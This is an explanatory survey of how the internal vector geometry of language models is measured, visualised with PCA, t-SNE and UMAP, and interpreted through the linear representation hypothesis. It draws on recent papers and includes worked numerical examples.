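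Lee and colleagues take these counts as a sign that token embeddings lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space's 1,024. However, random points with no structure scored 611 on the same measure. Much of the reduction therefore comes from the method, and the informative part is how far a token's count falls below or above 611.

### Expansion and compression during training

As a model trains, its prediction error falls fairly steadily, but the geometry of its internal vectors changes in one direction and then another. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked this geometry using published copies saved throughout the training of two open model families, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion weights) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran 15,000 texts through each copy and recorded the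 last token's vector in the last layer. From these vectors they computed the effective rank and how quickly the variance falls from the strongest component to the weakest.

The paper describes three phases of training. During a short warmup, the vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions. In the second phase, which the paper calls entropy-seeking, their effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, compression-seeking phase, variance became concentrated in the strongest directions again, and the effective rank fell. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

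The phases coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a program that finds the longest matching stretch of text in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement rose during expansion, peaked towards its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

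A small artificial model reproduced the sequence only when some tokens were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When either condition was missing, the space only expanded and levelled off. In this model, training first separates the common tokens, and the rare ones later have to share directions already in use. Language models meet both conditions, so this is a plausible explanation. But the artificial model is linear, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Geometry and test scores change at about the same time, but so do many other things during training, so the timing doesn't show that one causes the other.

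In one experiment that altered the vectors, keeping only the ten strongest directions cut SciQ accuracy from 84 to 23 percent in the 1-billion-weight Pythia and from 97 to 16 percent in the larger OLMo-2. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. As with the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet, large variance was a poor guide to how much the model relies on a direction.

Later stages of training also changed the geometry of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on example answers and on human preferences raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. The lower effective rank may reflect a narrower range of solutions.

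### Spread and prediction

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity with representation dispersion, the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. They grouped 100,000 512-token passages by perplexity and measured the dispersion of the last-layer vectors in each group. Passages that a model predicted well had more widely spread vectors. This held for Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, on encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. They also compared layers in Llama 3.2 1B and found no clear relation in the early layers but a stronger one in the deeper layers.

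Dispersion was also higher for questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, dispersion was 0.080 for sets of questions the model got wrong and 0.140 for sets it got right. The perplexity of the questions was almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.5. The model may separate questions more clearly when it can answer them. Alternatively, the wrong answers may be concentrated in a few subjects, whose questions resemble each other anyway.

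Dispersion is less useful for comparing models, because a wider spread does not always mean a better model. On QuAIL, a reading test, the dispersion for correctly answered questions was 0.19 in the Llama model with 1 billion weights, 0.13 in the one with 3 billion and 0.09 in the one with 8 billion, although the smallest model is not the best of the three.

### Training models to spread their vectors

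Li, Li and colleagues tested whether spread improves prediction by changing it directly. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch with an extra term that rewards dispersion in the last layer. On Wikipedia text, the term lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps from 83.0 to 82.0 at the best learning rate and by about three points at two others. Gains were larger when they trained on Wikipedia and Python code together and pushed apart only vectors from different sources. At the same learning rate, this lowered perplexity from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code.

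Li, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding crowding instead of spread, which raised perplexity from 83.0 to 101.7. This shows that forcing vectors together can harm a model, but not that ordinary models suffer from too little spread. The one-point gain is more relevant to that question. The runs were also very short, and the researchers say that causality remains unsettled.

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how the average cosine similarity between a text's token vectors changes from layer to layer. In small models such as GPT-2 Small and Qwen3 0.6B, it rose sharply with depth, a pattern they call condensation. Larger models in the same families showed less of it. To rule out other differences, the researchers trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in MLP width,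 and again found less condensation in the larger ones. In OLMo-3 7B, the rise with depth was strongest before training, and training gradually reversed it. Small models trained to imitate a larger one condensed about as much as others of their size.

Their remedy adds this term to the usual training loss:

dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ))

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between two token vectors and τ is a constant, normally 1. A pair pointing the same way adds 1 to the sum, a pair at right angles adds 0.61, and an opposite pair adds 0.37. Training lowers the loss by widening the angles.

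Liu and colleagues continued the training of existing models on 200 million tokens and averaged their scores on ten tests. Extra training helps by itself, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns:

| Model | Before | Ordinary extra training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

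The gains are small but consistent over three repeated runs. It is less certain that they come from the geometry. Periodically resetting the token embeddings during training, a method designed for another purpose, brought GPT-2 Small to 35.36, which was not significantly worse than the result with the dispersion loss.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The average of ten test scores rose from 34.84 to 36.01 with the dispersion loss, but four scores fell, including a drop of 3.5 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points. Excluding TruthfulQA, the average gain is about half a point. The paper gives no error estimate for this comparison.

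These experiments are good evidence that adding the loss can help small models somewhat, but weaker evidence that crowding explains why small models perform worse. Liu and colleagues also compute cosines without first centring or standardising the vectors. Three coordinates produce nearly all of the similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, so the loss could reduce the measured crowding there just by shrinking those coordinates.

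### What models of one family share

When two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, their coordinates can't be compared directly, but the distances between vectors within each model can. Lee and colleagues selected the same 20,000 tokens in several models, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, and checked whether pairs that were close in one model were also close in another. Within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the correlations between models' similarities were mostly high. Each base Llama model and its instruction-tuned version had almost identical token geometry.

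The Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion weights, were an exception and had much less in common. So were the larger Llama models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Only their unembeddings matched those of the other models. Lee and colleagues assume that models of one family share much of their training data, which could explain the similarity, but they had no details of that data.

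Shared geometry lets researchers move a steering vector from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction they add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Lee and colleagues took the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens in two models and fitted a matrix that maps the first model's unembeddings as closely as possible onto the second's. They multiplied the first model's steering vector by this matrix and added the result to the second model's activations.

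Researchers moved vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. They tested the larger model on questions with two possible answers, such as a choice between a million dollars today and a billion in a year. In most cases, the imported vector changed the model's answers in much the same way as its own vector did. In GPT-2 models, imported vectors also made freely written text less toxic, usually by about as much as the model's own vectors did.

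The method works partly because a vector added to the residual stream in the middle of the model can still be present at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens whose unembeddings point the same way. Nearest-neighbour analysis gives some support for this. Lee and colleagues took a vector for short-sighted choices from the 8-billion-parameter model, mapped it into the 3-billion-parameter model and reversed its direction. The reversed vector's nearest tokens in the smaller model included "Wait" and "waiting", but also "two" and "three".

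## Drawing the space in two dimensions

Researchers often draw a model's vectors as points on a page, because the eye picks out groups and outliers quickly. The drawing replaces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in each vector with two, and it can't do this without changing some of the distances between vectors. (The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference.)

Three points on a flat page are all the same distance apart if they form an equilateral triangle. Four points need at least three dimensions, where they can form the corners of a triangular pyramid. The nearest approximation on a flat page is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. Each further dimension allows one more equidistant point, so a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold 4,097 of them.

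Token embeddings come fairly close to this arrangement. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine. The average cosines that *LLaCO* found in eight embedding tables therefore correspond to distances of about 1.4 between random tokens and 1.0 to 1.2 between closest neighbours, so a token's closest neighbour is 70 to 90 percent as far away as a random token. No flat drawing can reproduce thousands of distances this similar, so every method distorts some of them.

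### PCA plots

A PCA plot uses the first two principal components as its axes and places each vector by its projections onto them.

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along all the principal components, and a two-dimensional PCA plot includes only the first two terms. The vectors are therefore at least as far apart as their points in the plot, and even vectors whose points overlap may differ along a component that the plot doesn't show.

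A PCA plot shows only the share of the total variance that lies along its two axes. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a critical review of such methods, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-number vectors. The first two components held 6.6 percent of the variance, and the plot was a blurry cloud without useful structure. For a set of mouse brain cells, the share was 49.1 percent, and the plot clearly separated the three major classes of cell. A PCA plot is hard to interpret without this percentage, because a shapeless cloud may only mean that the structure lies in other components.

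### t-SNE

A method called t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up most of the distances and tries to keep each point's neighbours. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It first converts distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / sum over all other points k of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

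where d_ij is the distance between the two points and σ_i sets the width of the neighbourhood around i. Suppose there are three other points, at distances 1, 1 and 2, and 2σ_i² is 1. The probabilities are then 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

The user chooses a perplexity, which is the same measure as for language models but here gives the effective number of neighbours. In the example it is 2.2, because two neighbours have most of the probability and a third has a little. The program adjusts σ_i separately for each point until the perplexity matches the chosen value, typically between 5 and 50. Neighbourhoods are therefore narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones, which removes much of the difference in density from the picture.

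After averaging the two probabilities for each pair and dividing by the number of points, the program has a value p_ij for every pair. It computes a corresponding value for the points on the page, using their distance D_ij there:

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / sum over all pairs k, l of (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

Using 1/(1 + D²) for similarity on the page addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle only quadruples its area, so the page has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance from any given point. With this formula, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 10 on the page, compared with about 2.1 for the bell-shaped curve exp(−D²). Moderately distant points can therefore move much farther out, which opens gaps between clusters.

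Finally, the program shifts the points on the page step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of values, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all pairs of p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Drawing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to the sum. For example, a pair with a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.01 adds 0.23. Drawing distant points close together adds little, and only because it leaves less probability for other pairs. The picture can also change with the points' starting positions, which the original version chooses at random, so newer programs usually start from an informative layout such as a PCA plot.

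In a t-SNE picture, points that lie close together are mostly neighbours in the original space. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, and t-SNE preserved local neighbourhoods best. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all the distances, best preserved the overall layout. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE showed small groups such as the articles about a single country. A cluster's size, the width of the gap next to it and its position relative to distant clusters are much less reliable.

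### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) presented a faster alternative, *UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection). It builds a network of neighbouring points and then lays out that network in two dimensions.

For each point i, the program finds the k nearest neighbours, where k is a setting called n_neighbors. It subtracts the distance to the very nearest one, ρ_i, from each distance d, divides by a local scale σ_i and turns the result into a weight:

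weight = exp(−(d − ρ_i) / σ_i)

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The link between two points can have a different weight from each end, because each point has its own scale. The program combines the two weights by adding them and subtracting their product, so 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8.

The layout step minimises the cross-entropy, another measure of mismatch, between the weights in the network and similar weights computed from positions on the page. In practice, linked points attract each other and randomly drawn pairs push each other apart. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021), a tutorial, describes this use of random pairs as negative sampling, the same shortcut that word2vec uses. A second setting, min_dist, limits how tightly neighbours can pack together.

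UMAP has stronger attraction than t-SNE, so its clusters are more compact and the gaps between them look cleaner. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE showed more of the subtopics. The cleaner gaps come from the method, so they are not evidence of sharper divisions in the data. In UMAP and t-SNE maps of human genotypes, for example, a person whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

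UMAP plots support conclusions about neighbourhoods and large groups. They show little about density, because UMAP's rescaling around each point evens it out, and they don't preserve shapes such as circles or straight lines. McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE, but an analyst who needs the overall arrangement should also draw a PCA plot.

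### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Mathematicians had already proved that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Users usually need to do the reverse and infer clusters in the data from clusters in the picture. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that readers can't tell from the picture how strong the clusters in the data are.

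The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. The distances in the earlier example were 1, 1 and 2, so their squares are 1, 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each gives 101, 101 and 104. The factor exp(−100) now appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities are still 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. t-SNE therefore draws the same picture, even though the third point used to be twice as far away as the others and is now only 1.5 percent farther.

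Bergam and colleagues measure cluster strength mainly with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for barely separated ones. For any dataset with a positive average score, there is another with exactly the same possible t-SNE pictures and a score arbitrarily close to 0. Even a picture with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation.

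Points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Bergam and colleagues proved that any picture t-SNE can produce can also come from a dataset arbitrarily close to a simplex. They took 200 points whose squared distances were within 1 percent of being equal, and got completely different pictures by changing the distances within that margin. They also made an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's points were nearly equally far apart, but its t-SNE picture was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

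Members of each of the impostor's clusters really are closer to one another, if only slightly, because adding a constant leaves the order of every point's neighbours unchanged. t-SNE's insensitivity to such a constant can even be useful, since random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more nearly equal as the dimensions increased, but the t-SNE plot still showed two clusters. A t-SNE cluster of embeddings can therefore reflect a real but tiny difference, and the analyst has to measure its size another way.

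Adding one point can also destroy a cluster picture. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly. When they added one point at the average of all 400, the two clusters disappeared. In a large simplex, where all points are equally far apart, each point is only about 71 percent as far from the centre as from any other point. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and absorbed much of the neighbour probability that had held the clusters together. The effect also occurred with 5,000 points, while PCA plots hardly changed. In a test with 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by vectors from the language model RoBERTa, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE picture. These points were designed to disrupt the picture, but a dataset with many near-average vectors could contain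 similar ones by accident.

Conversely, t-SNE can understate how far extreme outliers lie from the rest of the data. Another theorem shows that, for large datasets, t-SNE can't draw one point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the remaining points (or 3.3 units, if they are less than one unit wide). In practice, the gaps were far smaller. A PCA plot of 5,050 financial records kept most of the 50 fraudulent ones apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records.

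Bergam and colleagues ran experiments on UMAP but have no proofs for it. UMAP also drew similar clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions, and it was as unstable as t-SNE on the near-simplex data. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

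### Attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA

In a 2026 ICLR blog post, Ning and colleagues reported finding the separation between attention and MLP outputs by looking at such pictures. They ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and LLaMA-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, all from books published before 1919. They recorded each layer's output before the model added it to the residual stream, and selected the middle blocks, 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA. They call the first model GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but number its blocks from 0 to 11, as in GPT-2 Small.

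In the PCA plots, the two kinds of output occupied separate regions in both models. They stayed separate after Ning and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so a difference in length can't explain the separation. However, each point is an average over all the passages. Averaging 64 vectors shrinks independent variation between them about eightfold, which makes any gap look clearer than it is for individual vectors.

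The UMAP plots avoid this problem. Ning and colleagues fitted the map to 100,000 individual vectors, using cosine similarity, and then placed 500,000 others on it. Attention and MLP outputs again formed separate groups. Because PCA and UMAP distort data differently, their agreement makes an artefact unlikely. The separation applies to what the layers add to the residual stream and does not mean that the stream splits in two.

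Ning and colleagues repeated their UMAP plots to check how stable they were. The GPT-2 plots barely changed. The LLaMA plots showed the separation every time, but in some runs a few isolated points lay so far out that everything else shrank into a small area. Of the six runs they show, three had no such outliers, two had moderate ones and one had severe ones. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings did not get rid of them.

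In one of these maps, Ning and colleagues traced the outliers in the first 15 passages. One was the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in an old recipe book, at the MLP output of block 20. Another 137 came from a single passage, all at the attention output of block 19 and nearly all for the vertical bar character. The full stop and the bars practically overlapped on the map, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, meaning the two vectors were almost at right angles.

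To study how a token's position affects its vector, Ning and colleagues used PCA rather than UMAP, which would have bent the shapes. They averaged over passages and layers, kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2's positions formed a winding curve in every pair, which fits earlier findings that its position vectors form a helix. LLaMA's early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud. This may be because of how LLaMA encodes position, or because attention outputs become more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows.

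### Interactive viewers

An interactive viewer lets the analyst select points, read the text behind them and switch between methods. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also shows where its maps are unreliable. The user picks a word, and the program draws a map for each layer of BERT, with bands connecting each use of the word from layer to layer. The maps come from PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, a variant that keeps the maps of successive layers comparable.

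The program also finds clusters in the original space and outlines them on the map. If an outline spreads across much of the map, the map has split the cluster or misplaced some of its points. Lines connect each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, a coloured grid shows the original distances, and other colours mark points with many false or missing neighbours. Clusters have labels such as "noun", each with a certainty value. This value is high only if most of the cluster's points fit the label and most of the points that fit the label are in the cluster.

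A computational linguist tried the program on three ambiguous words. For "strike", many lines in the PCA maps of the middle layers ran between clusters, which showed that PCA had separated true neighbours. Aligned UMAP did better and isolated the uses in "hunger strike". For "cell", PCA did well. Its first component separated mobile phones from the other meanings, and in some layers the second separated biological cells from prison cells. The quality colours indicated a problem in the Aligned UMAP maps, but the clustering program had caused it by merging three meanings that the map kept apart.

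The maps for "post" were the most misleading. In the early layers, all uses of the word had very similar vectors, but Aligned UMAP drew distinct clusters. The lines showed that many points were in a different cluster from their nearest neighbours. The linguist concluded that one indicator was not enough to judge a map.

These case studies are small, with up to about 150 points per layer. The other feedback came from three visualisation experts, who found the quality scores among the hardest parts to interpret. LayerFlow also moves clusters vertically so that the bands don't overlap, which further distorts the distances.

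### Checking a picture

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by other means. For example, an analyst might collect 100 sentences containing the word "bank", map the word's activations at layer 10 with UMAP and see two clusters, one financial and one about rivers.

The first check uses the original activations. The analyst labels the sentences by reading them, without looking at the map, and computes the silhouette score of the two meanings from the original distances. If uses with the same meaning are 1.30 apart on average and uses with different meanings are 1.35 apart, the score is about 0.04, and the wide gap on the map greatly exaggerates the difference. The analyst should also list the nearest neighbours of a few points, especially those at the edges, and standardise the activations first if a few coordinates dominate the distances.

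The second check is to redraw the map with different random seeds and settings. *Embryology of a Language Model* by Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) is a good example. Its UMAP plots show how each of a small model's 16 attention heads affects its prediction of a token, rather than its activations. The plots contained a protruding "fin" of space characters that followed other spaces. Wang and colleagues varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. The fin also appeared in three more models trained from different random starts. It did not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, although the first two alone held 98 percent of the variance. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern without UMAP by showing that the average values of the original vectors changed with the number of preceding spaces.

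Next, the analyst can compute trustworthiness, a score that penalises false neighbours. For each point i, it looks at the k nearest points on the map and finds those that were not among the k nearest originally. If such a point j was really the r_ij-th nearest, it adds r_ij − k to the penalty. With n points,

trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × total penalty

With 100 sentences and k = 5, if every point has one false neighbour that was really its 50th nearest, the total penalty is 100 × 45 = 4,500 and the score is 0.90. A perfect map scores 1, but a map with randomly placed points scores about 0.5. A companion score, continuity, penalises true neighbours that the map has moved away. Sevastjanova and colleagues list trustworthiness under missing neighbours, but the standard version counts false ones. Both scores depend only on the order of neighbours. The impostor data had the same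 order as the original, so the same picture would get the same trustworthiness for both, and a high score can't replace the first check.

The last check is to compare the results with data that contain no pattern. Shuffling the two labels among the 100 sentences many times shows which silhouette scores arise by chance. If 0.04 is higher than nearly all of them, the difference between the meanings is real, though small. To test the map, the analyst can shuffle each coordinate separately across the activations and run UMAP again with the same settings. This preserves each coordinate's values but breaks the relations between coordinates. If the shuffled data also form two neat clusters, the original map is not evidence that the model separates the meanings.

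## Concepts as directions

In the toy model of the first section, the direction (1, −1) separated the financial "bank" from the river bank. According to the linear representation hypothesis, real language models also represent concepts such as gender, tense or the language of a text as directions in embedding space. If so, a researcher can measure a concept by projecting an embedding onto its direction, and change it by adding a vector along that direction.

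Researchers mean different things by the hypothesis, and the toy vectors happen to fit all of them. Some mean a constant displacement: changing the concept moves the vector by the same amount, whatever else the text is about. Adding (1, −1) to the river bank, (1, 2), gives the money bank, (2, 1). Others mean a readout: a linear function of the vector gives the value of the concept, as the projection onto (1, −1) did for the two meanings of "bank". Others again describe each activation as a sum of feature directions:

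activation = constant + x₁ × direction₁ + x₂ × direction₂ + …

Each coefficient x is the strength of one feature. For example, the vector for "bank" in the financial sense is (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1), where (1, 0) is the direction for money and (0, 1) is the direction for water. Work on superposition and sparse autoencoders starts from this description.

In a real model, one of these can hold without the others. Suppose that changing a concept moves one text from (−1, 0) to (1, 7) and another from (−1, 7) to (1, 0). The first coordinate always shows the concept's value, so the readout is perfect. But the displacements, (2, 7) and (2, −7), point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.85. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), some papers cite the hypothesis only to justify linear methods such as probes and steering vectors, without testing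 it.

### Directions from averages

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference in means. The analyst runs the model on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, records activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts the second average from the first. If the activations for the financial uses of "bank" are (2, 1) and (4, 1) and those for the river uses are (1, 2) and (1, 4), the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the direction is (2, −2).

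Averaging cancels random variation within each group, but not other differences between the groups. If the financial sentences all come from newspapers and the river sentences from novels, the direction will also reflect the difference in style, so researchers try to use texts that differ only in the concept.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly or soft–hard. For each scale, they chose ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted the vector of one word from that of the other, and averaged the ten differences. Each word's vector was the average of its activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. They took the activations from layer 8 of a Llama model with 3 billion weights and layer 40 of one with 70 billion.

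They then projected 360 other words onto the 32 directions and compared the results with ratings of the same words by 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations were above 0.3 on every scale and above 0.8 on the best ones, so the directions approximate what people mean by the scales, though only loosely on some.

A correlation with human ratings shows that the information is present. Steering tests whether the model responds to it. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the activation w of a word to

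w′ = w + α × (length of w) × f

where f is the concept direction scaled to length 1. They set α to 0.33, so the push was a third as long as the activation itself. In trials, a push of this size changed the model's answers without making them incoherent.

The researchers asked the model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with one adjective or its opposite, and compared the probabilities of the two answers with and without steering. They changed only the activations at that word. The answer comes from a later token, so the change could affect the answer only if attention carried information from the word to that token. This is a better test than pushing the final activation straight towards the desired answer.

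Steering is limited as evidence because a large push can produce an activation that never occurs with ordinary text, and the model's reaction to it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A complementary test removes the direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it. Removing (1, −1) turns both the money bank and the river bank into (1.5, 1.5), so any part of the model that relied on the difference between them should fail.

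### Counterfactual word pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the hypothesis precise for the end of the model, where the last activation is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. It defines a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays fixed. "King" and "queen", which differ only in gender, are a counterfactual pair for that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, since a word can't be French and Russian at once.

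Suppose a model with two numbers per vector has these unembeddings:

| | male | female |
|---|---|---|
| lower case | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, −1) |
| capitalised | King (0, 1) | Queen (2, 1) |

Going from male to female adds (2, 0) in both rows, and capitalising adds (2, 2) in both columns. Dividing both vectors by 2 gives (1, 0) as the gender direction and (1, 1) as the capitalisation direction.

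A constant displacement between unembeddings is automatically a readout of the last activation. For a last activation h, the sum in the softmax formula cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, which leaves

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (queen − king)

If every male–female pair differs along the same direction, the projection of h onto that direction determines the odds for all of them, up to a scale factor for each pair.

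Although (1, 0) is the best direction for reading gender, steering with it also affects capitalization. Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by (1, 0) · (2, 0) = 2, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by (1, 0) · (2, 2) = 2. Adding (1, −1), the best direction for changing gender alone, also raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 but leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged.

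The definition applies to a narrow range of concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pairs of single tokens express a concept such as truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" can differ in gender or in rank in a deck of cards.

### Why angles need an inner product

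The cosine similarity between two concept directions depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the toy table, the gender and capitalisation directions have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, which suggests that the concepts are related. If we multiply the first number of every unembedding by ten, the directions become (10, 0) and (10, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.995. The model's outputs stay exactly the same if we also divide the first number of every last-layer activation by ten. For instance, an activation of (2, 3) has dot products of 2 and 5 with the original directions. After the change, the activation is (0.2, 3), and its dot products with the new directions are still 2 and 5.

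A model's output probabilities stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the unembeddings, as long as the activations undergo the matching inverse one. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so training doesn't favour one version over another. Angles between concept directions therefore have no meaning until the analyst chooses an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors, such as the ordinary dot product, that determines lengths and angles.

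Park and colleagues choose a rule that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Under this assumption they arrive at

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. For the four toy words, Cov has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the capitalisation direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1), whose dot product with the gender direction (1, 0) is 0. The two concepts are now perpendicular, and they stay perpendicular if one stretches the first axis tenfold, because the covariance changes too.

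Multiplying the inverse by the gender direction gives (1, −1), the vector that changed gender without affecting capitalisation. The causal inner product thus converts readout directions into steering directions. In practice, using it means whitening the unembeddings and then measuring ordinary angles. Requiring perpendicularity still leaves one free number per dimension in the inner product. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting these numbers, and they use the simplest option.

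"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using 27 concepts such as verb tenses, plurals and pairs of languages. For each concept, it averaged the vector differences of all word pairs but one, then projected the remaining pair's difference onto that average. The true pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, but related ones, such as different verb forms, did not. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages.

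For steering, they used sentence openings such as "Long live the", which the model was most likely to complete with "king". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the first choice, and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. These results are only partly independent confirmation, because much of the effect follows from the earlier measurements. The change in log odds equals the amount of the vector added times the causal inner product of the gender direction with queen − king, and the test of word pairs had already measured that alignment. They also added the vector after the last block, so no later layer has to use it.

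Ordinary cosines often give sensible results even though the training objective does not fix them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers an explanation based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the model. In a simplified model of language, gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although other solutions meet the objective equally well.

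### Different hypotheses under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that displacement, readout and feature sums are separate claims, so evidence for one need not support the others. The group in the title is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations. The paper mainly calls for researchers to state which transformations of the vectors they treat as mere changes of description.

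Displacements and readouts change differently when the coordinates of the activations change. Suppose a concept's displacement and readout are both (1, 1), so that their cosine is 1. If the first axis of the activations is stretched tenfold, the displacement becomes (10, 1), and the readout must become (0.1, 1) to give the same values as before. Their cosine is now about 0.2, although only the coordinates have changed. Comparing a displacement directly with a readout, or using one in place of the other, therefore assumes a particular inner product.

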